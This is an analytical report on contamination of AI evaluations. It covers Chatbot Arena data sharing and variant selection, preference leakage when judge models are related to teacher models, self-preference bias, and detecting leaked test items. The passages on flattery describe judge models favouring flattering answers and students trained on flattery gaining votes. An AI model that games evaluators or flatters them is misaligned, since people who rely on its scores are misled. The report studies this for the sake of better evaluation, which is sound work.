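The prompts in a fixed set such as AlpacaEval stay the same for years, so they have time to enter training data. Chatbot Arena seemed safe from this because its visitors write new prompts every day, and developers cannot train on prompts that have not been written yet. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, a statement of the site's rules that Arena has since replaced, justified building another evaluation on the grounds that static benchmarks are prone to contamination and that a continuous stream of prompts from real people would reduce the problem.

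Visitors to a live voting site repeat each other's questions, and the companies whose models compete on the site receive those questions as they come in. A model may therefore have been trained on some of the prompts it is later tested on.

### How the prompts reach developers

A provider that runs a model on its own servers receives every prompt that Arena sends to the model, but not the votes that follow. Providers had to request those. Under its old policy, LMArena gave providers who asked early access to data that included their own models' answers, and for unreleased models it shared samples of up to 20% of the votes. Anyone else can wait for the public releases. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) combines two of these releases, from the summers of 2024 and 2025, which together contain about 128,000 battles.

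*The Leaderboard Illusion* is the main study of how much Arena data each model provider receives. A team led by Cohere, an AI company with its own models on Arena, estimated each provider's share from the number of battles its models had played. OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. Together with Meta and Anthropic, they had received 62.8%, while the Allen Institute for AI, Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley had received less than 1% combined.

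These are shares of model appearances, and each battle has two models. If models were paired at random, a company with a fifth of the appearances would receive more than a third of the prompts. The estimates show which companies could have stored prompts and trained on them, but they don't show which companies did so.

A provider can raise its share by entering more models. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Arena also shows some models more often than others. In the team's scrape of about 5,900 battles from early 2025, one unreleased Google model appeared in 52 of 152 battles on a single day, and a new OpenAI model appeared in 34 of 100. The Allen Institute's models never exceeded about 3%. The Google and OpenAI figures come from peak days in small samples, so they exaggerate the usual gap. Arena says it shows the best models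 more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

Arena also objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models because it left out models such as Llama and Gemma, which have public weights but more restrictive licences. Arena put the share for all open models at 40.9%. The team's published shares for the two groups, 8.9% and 29.7%, add up to 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

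### How often prompts come back

To measure how often prompts were repeated, the team used 197,217 single-question conversations that Arena had sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. Arena's public releases were unsuitable because Arena removes duplicates before publishing. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. The figure was 9% with near-duplicates included, meaning prompts that an embedding model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for similarity.

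Repetition within a month was higher. Removing exact duplicates cut the data by a fifth on average, and by 26.5% in March 2025. Visitors may not have submitted all of these duplicates, since a battle between two Cohere models would send Cohere the same prompt twice.

The 7.3% is the share of December's prompts that returned in January. The inflation formula instead requires the share of January's prompts that a developer had already seen, and the two shares can differ if a few prompts are very popular or one month is busier. Cohere also saw only part of the traffic. A company with several times as many prompts on file would recognise more of the incoming ones, and Arena's own analysis found that about a quarter of each day's prompts were repeats.

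*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that over 99.9% of prompts in Arena data occurred only once for a given pair of models. This figure doesn't measure repetition across the whole site, because the same two models would rarely get the same question twice even if visitors asked it every day.

Repeated prompts alone can't inflate a score by much. If 9% of the coming month's prompts are repeats, a model with a 45% win rate would gain only 5 percentage points by winning every battle on them. A larger gain would have to come from the other 91%, through training on similar prompts, which is tuning to the test distribution.

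Old prompts resemble new ones less as time passes. The share of prompts in Russian grew from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, and the share in all languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5% by January 2025. A developer with last month's prompts therefore knows more about next month's than one who has only an old public release.

### Three models, three amounts of Arena data

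The Cohere-led team tested how much Arena data can help by fine-tuning the same 7-billion-parameter base model three times. Each run lasted 1,300 steps with 128 examples per step, or about 166,000 examples. The runs differed only in the share of examples that came from Arena battles, which was 0%, 30% or 70%. The rest came from a private collection that covered instruction following, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. GPT-4o compared the models' answers to the 500 Arena-Hard prompts with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The team also compared the two models trained on Arena data with the one trained on none, and tested all three on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

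| Arena share of training data | Arena examples processed, approx. | Win rate against Llama | Win rate against the 0% model | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 23.5% | 50.0% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 50,000 | 42.7% | 71.4% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 116,000 | 49.9% | 79.2% | 65.9% |

The win rate against Llama rose by 26.4 points. (The "112%" in the paper's abstract is this rise divided by the starting 23.5%.) With 500 prompts, the standard error is about 2 points, so chance can't explain the rise. The team did not tune the training settings and considers the result a conservative estimate, since some companies may be training on five to ten times as much Arena data. But almost three-quarters of the gain came with the first 30%, so further data would probably add much less.

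Because the number of examples was fixed, every Arena example replaced one from Cohere's private collection. The 0% model may have scored lower because its training included too few of the untidy requests that real people make. Leaving WildChat's real conversations out of Tülu 3's training also lowered its AlpacaEval score. The paper doesn't report a fourth run with real users' prompts from somewhere other than Arena, which would have shown how much of the gain was specific to Arena.

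### Were the test prompts in the training data?

*The Leaderboard Illusion* calls Arena-Hard a held-out set, but it does not describe searching the Arena training data for Arena-Hard's 500 prompts or removing them. All 500 were originally typed into Arena, so the training data could include some of them.

Copied prompts are unlikely to explain the whole gain. For them to raise the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, at least 173 of the 500 test prompts would have to be copies, and the model would have to win every comparison on them. The dates also make copying on that scale less likely. Arena-Hard dates from early 2024, and most of the full Arena conversations that the Cohere-led team lists among its sources are from June 2024 or later. Still, the Tülu check showed that chatbot traffic can contain a large part of a benchmark, and a smaller overlap could have contributed a few points. If 10% of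 Arena-Hard had leaked and the model had gained 30 points on those prompts, the leak would account for 3 of the 26 points gained overall.

The paper also doesn't specify who wrote the training answers, describing the data only as "samples from Arena battles". Each battle record contains answers from two models. If the team trained its 7B model on the answers that visitors preferred, it was learning to imitate chatbots that were often much larger. Some of the gain would then come from the quality of those answers, and might have appeared with prompts from any source. Some of the answers could also have come from GPT-4o, the judge in the experiment, which might favour a model trained on its own writing. These explanations are weaker if Cohere instead had one of its own models write new answers.

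The team could easily have closed both gaps by removing anything resembling an Arena-Hard prompt and having a single model write the answers for both collections.

### Arena's reply

Arena replied that the experiment's gain on Arena-Hard doesn't demonstrate a gain on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, because Arena-Hard is a static benchmark of 500 prompts that uses a judge model and no human labels.

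That is correct, since the paper reports no human votes on the three models. The team had submitted private variants of other Cohere models to Arena, so it could probably have collected some. But Arena also misstated the paper's claim as a 112% gain "in Chatbot Arena". The abstract gives that figure for Arena-Hard.

The researchers did go beyond their evidence elsewhere. In their introduction, they conclude that training on Arena data can significantly improve a model's ranking. In its web summary of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Cohere describes the models as "judged on new battles" and warns of inflated leaderboard scores in the next cycle, although the experiment used only old prompts and a judge. The version published at NeurIPS in 2025 keeps the Arena-Hard result, and Singh, Nan and colleagues still present it in their conference slides as a risk of overfitting to Arena.

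The experiment's designers defend it by citing Arena-Hard's 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings. Arena-Hard's developers built it to predict those rankings, so it would be odd to trust it for that purpose and dismiss it here. However, a correlation across many models doesn't guarantee that a change to one model will move both scores equally. Better models tend to win on both tests, which is enough to produce a high correlation. A change in style, such as the longer answers that raised AlpacaEval scores, can still improve a judge model's ratings without making people prefer the answers.

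Training on real visitors' prompts probably affects visitors' votes, but the size of the effect is unknown. No later study seems to have measured it by testing models trained this way with voters.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Cohere competes on the leaderboard and began the study after noticing that Arena showed its model less often than those of commercial rivals. Arena now earns its money from evaluation, and Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar*, reported that its paid service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue.

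### What the flat MMLU scores mean

The team included MMLU to see whether the gains extended beyond Arena-like prompts. MMLU accuracy changed little, and they concluded that Arena data mainly raises Arena scores.

MMLU is a poor check for this purpose. It asks multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a model learns most of what it needs to answer them before fine-tuning starts. A developer could make a chatbot much clearer, more complete and better at following instructions without changing its MMLU score. Flat scores are therefore to be expected whether the Arena data taught the model only to please Arena's visitors or made it a better assistant for everybody.

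The scores suggest that training on Arena data did little damage. The 30% model lost 2.1 points, more than sampling error would explain, but the 70% model lost only 0.6, so the loss doesn't grow with the amount of Arena data. The paper defines "overfitting" as good performance on familiar examples with degraded performance on unfamiliar ones. With so little degradation, the term fits these results poorly.

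A fair check would use open-ended requests from people who have never visited Arena, such as a company's own customers, and have people rather than a judge model choose between the answers. If the Arena-trained model gained 26 points on Arena-Hard and 20 on those requests, most of its improvement would be general. A gain of only 2 on those requests would mean the critics are right that little of the improvement carries over beyond Arena.

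### Trying many variants, and Llama 4 Maverick

The dispute over private testing is about selection rather than leakage, although each extra variant also gives its developer more prompts. The Cohere-led team identified 27 unreleased Meta models on Arena between January and March 2025 by asking anonymous models who had made them. In the team's simulation, keeping the best of 20 variants raised the expected score by about 50 points, though a summary in the same paper still lists 100 points for ten variants. Arena replied that the result depends on how much variation in quality the team assumed. It estimated the effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the effect falls to zero as new votes come in.

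The two estimates are largely compatible because they rest on different assumptions. For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, the paper's appendix gives a gain of 17.7 points. It gets 56 only by assuming that the variants' true strengths differ, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The voting noise at that stage has a standard deviation of 6.3, so true differences account for about nine-tenths of the variance in the measured scores (400 out of 440). Most of the 56-point gain would therefore remain however many new votes were collected, because the developer would have found a variant that Arena's voters do prefer. Arena considers this the purpose of a good benchmark. The critics reply that only some developers got so many tries.

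Meta's Llama 4 Maverick shows how high a model tuned for those voters can rank. It entered the leaderboard in second place in April 2025, but the version that earned the score wasn't the one Meta released. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the released version to the site.

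That account describes Meta tuning a model to the voters' preferences, not a prompt leak. The tuning may have worked exactly as intended. The failure was that readers thought the score described a model they could use.

### Arena's current rules

Arena has since tightened its rules for models tested before release. Its policy as of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a provider that wants a score published before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it has retested it. In its reply to the Cohere-led team, Arena had promised to mark a model's score as provisional until it received 2,000 fresh votes if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The policy now labels any model tested anonymously before release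 "preliminary" until it has "enough" votes, without giving a number.

Arena still lets companies test several variants privately, as its capacity allows. The researchers had asked it to set a public limit, such as three variants at a time, and to publish every score permanently, but Arena has done neither. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) asked only for a footnote to each top score giving the number of variants the company had tried and how the others had done, which the policy doesn't require either.

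Arena's rules on data are, if anything, looser than before. When Arena tests an unreleased model, it removes personal details from the conversation data and shares the data with the provider, for the stated purpose of helping the provider improve its models. The rules no longer include the old 20% limit, and they don't forbid training on the conversations. The April 2026 version also mentioned showing new and leading models more often. The October version refers more vaguely to adjustments for the leaderboard's integrity and the user experience, so outsiders can't tell from it how much traffic a new model will get.

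### Cheating or good product work?

Companies have a legitimate reason to want real prompts, because training on them helps build better chatbots. Arena's visitors also benefit when later models handle their questions better. As long as the score is meant to predict how the same visitors will vote, training on their earlier prompts isn't leakage, even when some of those prompts recur.

Problems start when people use the score to predict how a model will do on other kinds of work. Arena limits prompts to 12,000 characters, which excludes most contracts and long reports. Its visitors are disproportionately software developers, and they like puzzles. *The Leaderboard Illusion* mentions a release of 33,000 conversations that includes dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) found that Arena's rankings differ substantially from one category of prompt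 to another. An overall rating could badly mislead a law firm choosing a model to review contracts, and more so if the developers have trained for the average Arena prompt.

There is a stronger objection to training on votes than to training on prompts. A developer who trains on prompts still has to produce good answers, and can check them for accuracy. Votes also reflect whatever made one answer look better at a glance. Willison notes that bulleted lists and answers of a particular length tend to do well on Arena, and *Who Defines "Best"?* adds that people often vote on problems where their preferences are an unreliable guide to correctness. A model trained on the votes can learn to favor those lists and lengths without becoming more useful. Arena's style correction removes part of this advantage, but it can only adjust for features that somebody has thought to measure.

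If OpenAI has a fifth of the data and a university lab has almost none, a gap between their models partly reflects that unequal access. This is a problem for a researcher who wants to know which training method works better. It matters much less to a buyer, who will use the finished model regardless of how it was trained. Equal access would make the comparison fairer, but it wouldn't make the scores any better at predicting what a buyer such as a law firm needs. It might even make them worse, if every developer then trained for Arena's visitors.

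Some critics would rather judge models by what customers choose. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison quotes, suggested using rankings from OpenRouter, a service through which companies switch between models, because its customers have real tasks and an incentive to choose well. Willison points out that one very large customer could distort such a ranking. A reader commenting on a post by Reiter (2025) argued that market signals aren't independent of leaderboards, since a vendor can exploit loopholes in Arena to climb the rankings. Price also affects usage, so a cheap model can lead a usage ranking without giving the best answers.

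Developers can avoid much of the trouble by disclosing what they trained on. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* tests a way of choosing the best model for each request, and states that its preference model had already seen most of the test prompts in training. Readers can discount the result accordingly. Critics would have little to object to if a company announced its Arena rating together with the amount of Arena data it had trained on and a result on requests from its own customers.

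The product defence doesn't apply to Arena-Hard, because its 500 prompts are fixed and a developer who has trained on them can't tell from the score how the model will handle new ones. Before training on Arena conversations, a developer who plans to report an Arena-Hard score should remove any of those prompts from the data and report how many it removed.

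## When the judge model is related to the source of the training data

A developer could remove every test prompt from the training data and still benefit from preference leakage. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), who named the problem in *Preference Leakage*, say that it occurs when a judge gives a student model inflated scores because the judge is related to the student's teacher, the model that wrote the training answers. In symbols,

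E[S_J(y)] > E[S_K(y)]

where y stands for the student's answers, S for the score a judge gives them, J for the related judge, and K for an unrelated judge that is equally good at assessing quality. The extra marks come from habits of tone, layout and wording that the student copied from its teacher and that don't make its answers better.

A student model trained on its teacher's answers about gardening can pick up the teacher's style, and a judge related to the teacher can then favor that style in the student's answers about tax. Human annotators who later serve as raters create a similar problem, but a single judge model can evaluate thousands of student models.

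Li and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a teacher and a judge can be related. They can be the same model. One can inherit from the other, either as a further-trained version of it or by being trained on its output. Or they can belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT, which probably share much of their design and training data. All three relationships are common. When Li and colleagues looked at AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, each benchmark used GPT-4 as the judge and listed chatbots trained on the output of GPT models.

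### Three teachers marking each other's students

For their main experiment, the researchers had three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each answer the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They trained a copy of Mistral-7B and a copy of Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers, which gave three student models per base model. They started from versions without chat training because a chat-trained version might already have learned from another company's model. The students then answered the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 prompts, and all three teachers judged each pair of students that shared a base model.

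Both students in a pair had seen the same training prompts, so the effects of any overlap with the benchmarks should largely cancel.

Let WR(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of teacher i. The preference leakage score for two teachers is

PLS(i, j) = ½ · [ (WR(i, i) − A(i, j)) / A(i, j) + (WR(j, j) − A(j, i)) / A(j, i) ]

A(i, j) = ½ · [ WR(i, i) + WR(i, j) ]

Suppose each student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does. Its average win rate is 50%. Its win rate under its own teacher is 10 points above that average, and dividing 10 by 50 gives a score of 20%.

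In one real case, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student a win rate of 55.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, while Gemini gave the same student 36.8%. GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above the average of the two, 45.95%. Gemini gave its own student 63.2% and GPT-4o gave that student 44.9%, so Gemini's figure is 16.9% above their average. The score is the mean of these two percentages above average, 18.4%.

When there are no ties and the students are close in strength, the score roughly equals the gap between the two judges' win rates for the same student, which is 18.3 points here. Each judge's win rate is only about 9 points from the midpoint between the two, so the score does not mean that a win rate was inflated by 18.4 points.

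The table gives scores averaged over the two benchmarks, including pairs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers added later.

| Teachers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini and Claude | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |
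| Llama and Claude | −3.5% | 0.9% |

Chance can't explain the large scores, and repeated runs gave nearly the same results. However, the scores depend on how the judge's instructions are worded. Rewording them raised the Arena-Hard score for GPT-4o and Gemini, with Mistral students, from 28.7% to 38.7%.

### How the relation and the training method matter

Li and colleagues also tested whether the effect is inherited. They had the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini write answers, then trained new students on those answers. The score was 19.3% when the answers were to the original prompts and 22.3% when they were to different ones, so most of the effect passed to the new students.

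When GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro replaced the teachers as judges, the score fell to 8.9%. It fell further, to 2.8%, with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Some of the second drop may be unrelated to model family. Older judges are probably less consistent, and random votes pull every win rate towards 50%, which narrows the gap that the score measures.

Developers usually mix training data from several sources, so the researchers diluted each teacher's answers with human-written ones or with answers from many other models. The score rose with the teacher's share of the data, and there was no threshold below which the effect disappeared.

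The training method seemed to matter even more. The main experiment used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers word by word. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. It minimises

loss = −ln σ( β · [ ln(p(y_c) / p₀(y_c)) − ln(p(y_r) / p₀(y_r)) ] )

where y_c and y_r are the preferred and rejected answers, p is the probability the model now gives an answer, p₀ is the probability it gave before DPO began, and β controls how closely it stays to that starting point. The function σ is the same as in the reward-model loss.

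Supervised fine-tuning produced a score of 23.6% and DPO only 5.2%. Li and colleagues suggest that pairwise training leads to less memorisation, but the training data also differed. For supervised fine-tuning, the teachers wrote the answers. For DPO, the students first learned from human-written examples, and the teachers then only picked the better of two sampled answers to each prompt. The gap may therefore mean that students pick up a teacher's preferences more from the answers it writes than from the choices it makes between answers. If the teachers had written the answers in the DPO pairs, the DPO score might well have been higher.

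Smaller students tended to score higher, with 26.8% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama and 23.4% for an 8-billion one. In the translation experiment on leaked test items, by contrast, the larger model had gained more. Li and colleagues suspect that a small model picks up surface habits more easily than content. The trend is uneven, though, as the 3-billion-parameter model scored highest among the Qwen-2.5 students.

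### Favouritism without recognition

A judge might favour its students, the models trained on its data, because it recognises their writing. To test this, the researchers showed each judge two answers and asked which one its student had written. GPT-4o was right 52.0% of the time, Gemini 44.2% and Llama 29.8%, where guessing would give 50%. Yet when a BERT classifier was trained on 80% of the students' answers and tested on the rest, it identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, against 33% for guessing.

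The comparison was uneven because the classifier learned from thousands of labelled examples and the judges had none. Still, the students' answers clearly contain traces of their teachers. Llama's result is too far below 50% to look like guessing, so something in the answers may have led it to the wrong choice.

Li and colleagues tested which traces matter by having another model, Qwen-3-8B, rewrite the answers to remove one kind of feature while keeping the content. For GPT-4o and Gemini, removing style cut the score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing format cut it to 9.8%. For Llama and Gemini, the same changes cut it from 18.8% to 14.6% and 14.5%. Changing only the wording had less effect. Any rewriting by Qwen also makes the two students' answers sound more alike, so part of each drop may come from the rewriting itself.

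A judge could favour familiar writing without identifying its source. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four model families judge each other's answers and measured how predictable the text was to each judge. Text from the judge's own family was about twice as probable, per token, as text from other families. Controlling for predictability reduced the statistical link between shared family and votes by 61%. The researchers don't treat this as proof that predictability causes the preference, since a more predictable answer can also be better.

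In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge selections instead of written answers, which largely removed the influence of writing style. The judges did not favour their own selections when authorship was hidden and quality was controlled. This fits the idea that judges favour their own answers because of how they are written. Labelling a selection "self" raised its score regardless of who had made it, which is a reason to hide authorship from judge models as well as from people.

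### Bias or a real difference of taste?

The preference leakage score compares two judges with each other and uses no human judgments. In one case, Gemini gave its own student a 63% win rate and GPT-4o gave the same student 45%. If people would prefer the student in 63% of comparisons, Gemini is right and GPT-4o underrates the student by 18 points. If people would prefer it in 45%, GPT-4o is right and Gemini overrates it by 18 points. If the true figure is 54%, each judge is off by 9 points. The score is 18.4% in all three situations.

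Li and colleagues had three human annotators compare the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Measured against the annotators' judgements, Gemini favoured its own students most, GPT-4o less and Llama least. With 100 questions the standard error is about 5 points, so the evidence for a large bias in Gemini is stronger than the evidence for the exact order. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is consistent with the result for Llama. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, Llama judges showed no strong preference for their own family, while Gemma judges tended to overrate Gemma models.

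A score near zero doesn't rule out bias either. GPT-4o and Llama may agree about each other's student models because they have similar preferences, and both may be wrong by human standards. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a bias that judge models share, so averaging across several judges can't remove it.

A judge model's preference for a feature can inflate a score when people don't share that preference. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time and compared models' choices with people's. Judge models picked the more flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people picked it about half the time. A student model that learns flattery from its teacher would therefore get more votes from such a judge than from people. But the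 reward models in the study disagreed with people about list formatting only about 15% of the time, so a student that learns to use lists may have learned something people want.

In search engine research, *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* similarly reports that systems built with the help of a judge model also improve when people assess them. But it objects to using the same model to grade those systems, because the leaderboard then no longer measures what it was meant to.

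### Lessons from measurements of self-preference

Researchers have spent longer studying self-preference, a related bias in which a judge favours its own answers. Work published in 2026 found serious flaws in how earlier studies had measured it.

Many of those studies counted a judge's votes for its own answer when that answer was worse than its rival. But a model that can't answer a question may also be bad at judging answers to it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by replacing the judge's own poor answer with another model's poor answer to the same question. Over 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half the results lost statistical significance. On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers an average vote of 37.6%, only 4.9 points more than it gave other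 models' inferior answers. But some bias remained, with Gemma 2 9B still favouring its own inferior answers by 22.9 points.

Preference leakage scores don't have quite this flaw, because both judges read the same two answers and a judge that guesses pulls the score towards zero. A bigger threat is that one judge may be more skilled than the other. If Gemini's student is better than GPT-4o's, and Gemini is also better at recognising this, Gemini might prefer its student's answers 65% of the time and GPT-4o might prefer them 55% of the time. The score would then be about 10% with no favouritism at all. Such false positives could be common, because the model that writes the best training answers is plausibly also the best judge.

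Skill alone can't explain the AlpacaEval case, however. A weak judge should still put the better student ahead, only by a smaller margin, but GPT-4o and Gemini each put its own student ahead. GPT-4o's 55.1% is unlikely to be chance, since it is almost three standard errors above an even split on 805 prompts. The remaining explanations are favouritism or a difference in the kinds of response the judges prefer.

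*Who Judges Matters* comes closer to separating a judge's bias toward its own model family from the quality of that family's answers. Awuni and colleagues compared the support that one family's answers received from different judges. Judges from the same family gave 3.4 to 8.4 points more than the other judges, and the difference was 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi. The researchers found that comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others mostly measured which family wrote good answers. By that method, Qwen judges had a bias of 16 points and Yi judges had none.

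They then added human verdicts to the analysis for 248 of the comparisons. The family effect did not shrink, though it should have if it had only reflected better answers. The two annotators agreed only moderately, so finer differences in quality could still contribute to the effect. The study concerns finished models, and its researchers distinguish it from preference leakage in training. But the average lift of 6.7 points is close to the 8.9% that Li and colleagues found within a model series, and the two figures are on roughly the same scale.

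In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove quality differences by using only answers that two other judge models had scored within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale. The judges still favored their own answers, and more capable models were often no fairer. Human experts reviewed a sample chosen because it was hard to judge, and agreed with 79.8% of the automatic labels for whether answers were equal in quality.

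Comparing a judge's ratings with human ratings doesn't always show whether the judge favours its own answers. *Play Favorites* (2025), which used human ratings as its standard, warns that a judge may rate long answers higher than people do, whichever model wrote them. This general preference would look like self-favouritism if the judge's own answers are long, and could hide real self-favouritism if they are short.

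*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) found no sign of preference leakage in an applied test. The researchers trained two small models to coach dental hygiene students, using up to 3,800 scenarios and replies written by Claude Sonnet 5. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then scored the results on seven measures. If Claude favoured models trained on Claude's writing, its scores should have risen relative to GPT's as the training set grew. Its relative scores for correctness rose for one model and fell for the other, and they did not rise for both models on any measure. But Claude wrote even the smallest training set, so the comparison would miss the effect if 1,000 examples were enough to teach the style. The study also had no expert ratings to compare with the judges' scores.

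### Three Vicuna models on a real leaderboard

There is little evidence from working leaderboards. Li and colleagues compared the rankings of 41 models on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a GPT-4 model as the judge, with their rankings on Chatbot Arena, which uses human votes. Three sizes of Vicuna, a chatbot trained on conversations with ChatGPT, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval. The judge itself ranked one place higher. The paper calls this a substantial impact.

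An average shift of 1.33 places over three models is four places in total. The comparison gives no typical shift for unrelated models, and two benchmarks with different prompts and different kinds of judge will rank many models differently anyway. Ordinary item leakage could also have produced the same shift, because Vicuna's training conversations came from ShareGPT, which overlapped with AlpacaEval in the Tülu check.

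AlpacaEval is also unlikely to show the full effect. It compares every model with GPT-4 Turbo, the model on which the judge is built, so any bias toward Vicuna's GPT-like style competes with a bias toward GPT-4 Turbo's own style. In the laboratory experiment, each student was trained on one teacher's answers and compared with a student of a different teacher, which probably produces the largest gaps.

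### Correcting the judge

The simplest precaution is to choose an unrelated judge. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) used three judges from Google, NVIDIA and Mistral, and excluded the teacher's and student's model families. This precaution requires knowing the teacher model, which most companies don't disclose. Without that knowledge, a judge's approval may not be independent evidence of quality, as *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out.

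Li and colleagues also tried to correct a related judge, using comparisons that people had already labelled. They measured its "error bias", the difference between how often it wrongly chooses the favoured model's answer and how often it wrongly rejects it. Suppose the judge chose the favoured model's answer in 30 of 100 pairs where people preferred the other answer, and rejected it in 12 of 100 pairs where people preferred it. The error bias would be 30 − 12 = 18 points. Zero would mean that the judge makes both mistakes at the same rate.

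| Method | Error bias |
|---|---|
| No correction | 17.8 |
| Telling the judge to be impartial | 18.3 |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing before judging | 18.7 |
| One fixed correction for all comparisons | 20.7 |
| A correction estimated from similar comparisons | 7.3 |

The last method, contextual calibration, uses a held-out set to estimate the judge's bias in similar comparisons and adjusts its verdict by that amount. This fixed correction made matters worse, perhaps because the bias varies with the kind of question.

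Rewriting the students' answers narrowed the gap between judges in the earlier experiment, but paraphrasing did not help here. The two tests used different judges and data, but the contrast suggests that making two judges agree more doesn't necessarily bring either closer to human judgments.

The researchers call the calibration result preliminary. They don't report whether the corrected judge agreed with people more often overall, and a judge whose mistakes favour each side equally can still make many of them. According to the main text, one answer in each test pair comes from a student of GPT-4, and according to the appendix, the other comes from GPT-4 itself. If the appendix is right, the test mixes favouritism towards students with GPT-4's preference for its own answers, and the drop from 17.8 to 7.3 can't be attributed to either one alone.

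Changing how the judge evaluates answers may help even without a held-out set. Yang and colleagues had judges compare answers on one quality at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, and this cut self-preference by 31.5% on average. They did not test the method on models trained on the judge's outputs.

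## Testing a model for leaks when its training data is hidden

The n-gram searches that found test prompts in the first Skywork dataset only work on training data that an auditor can read. Most companies keep their training data private, including some that release their models' weights. An outsider then has to infer from the model's behaviour whether it trained on a test. Researchers have tried letting the model keep writing after its answer, changing test items in ways that shouldn't matter, comparing scores on published and unpublished items, and planting markers in a test before its release.

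### Letting the model write on

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* examined four base models, which have had only the first stage of training, on raw text. Evaluators usually give such a model several solved questions followed by a new one, and stop it after the answer because it would otherwise keep producing text in the same format. The researchers turned off the stopping rules and searched the extra text for other items from the same benchmark's test set. They excluded the current question and the solved examples, so every match was an item that was not in the model's input.

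A match had to include the whole question, all its options or accompanying text, and the official answer. Differences in capitals and spacing didn't matter, but paraphrases and different programs that solved the same problem didn't count. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, 85.4% of OpenBookQA and 80.1% of GSM8K. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 73.8% of HumanEval, while the DeepSeek model reproduced 9.1% and the Tencent model 6.7%.

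After answering one HumanEval problem, ERNIE wrote out the next four in the test set's order, with the official solutions and a misspelling ("examble") from the original. Such an exact match is hard to explain without exposure to the test. The order makes a copy of the dataset in the training text a more likely source than scattered quotations, but it doesn't show whether Baidu put the copy there on purpose or a crawler picked it up.

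WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning, is an exception because it consists of paired sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers. A model given one sentence can often produce the other without having seen it before. The output of all four models matched 12.6% to 14.4% of the test, but the researchers don't treat these matches as evidence of a leak.

Finding no match is much weaker evidence, since a model can train on a test without reproducing it. The result also depends on the output limit, which was 256 tokens per question on MMLU and 1,024 on OpenBookQA. ERNIE's 6.9% on MMLU therefore isn't comparable with its 85.4% on OpenBookQA.

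### Marking the leaked items wrong

The researchers then calculated an "Anti-Hack" score for each model by marking every reproduced item wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first to last among the four models. MiMo lost 5.0 points, DeepSeek's model 1.5 and Tencent's 1.3. WinoGrande matches accounted for more than a third of the loss for both DeepSeek's model and Tencent's.

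This correction can lower a score too much because it assumes that the model would have failed every leaked item without the leak. ERNIE's HumanEval score drops from 100 to 3.66, which would suggest that it can barely program. The published figures also allow a less severe estimate. Dividing the Anti-Hack score by the share of items that ERNIE did not reproduce gives its accuracy on those items, the clean-subset score described earlier.

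| Benchmark | Items reproduced | Original score | Anti-Hack score | Accuracy on the other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6 | 14.2 | about 97% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2 | 17.2 | about 86% |
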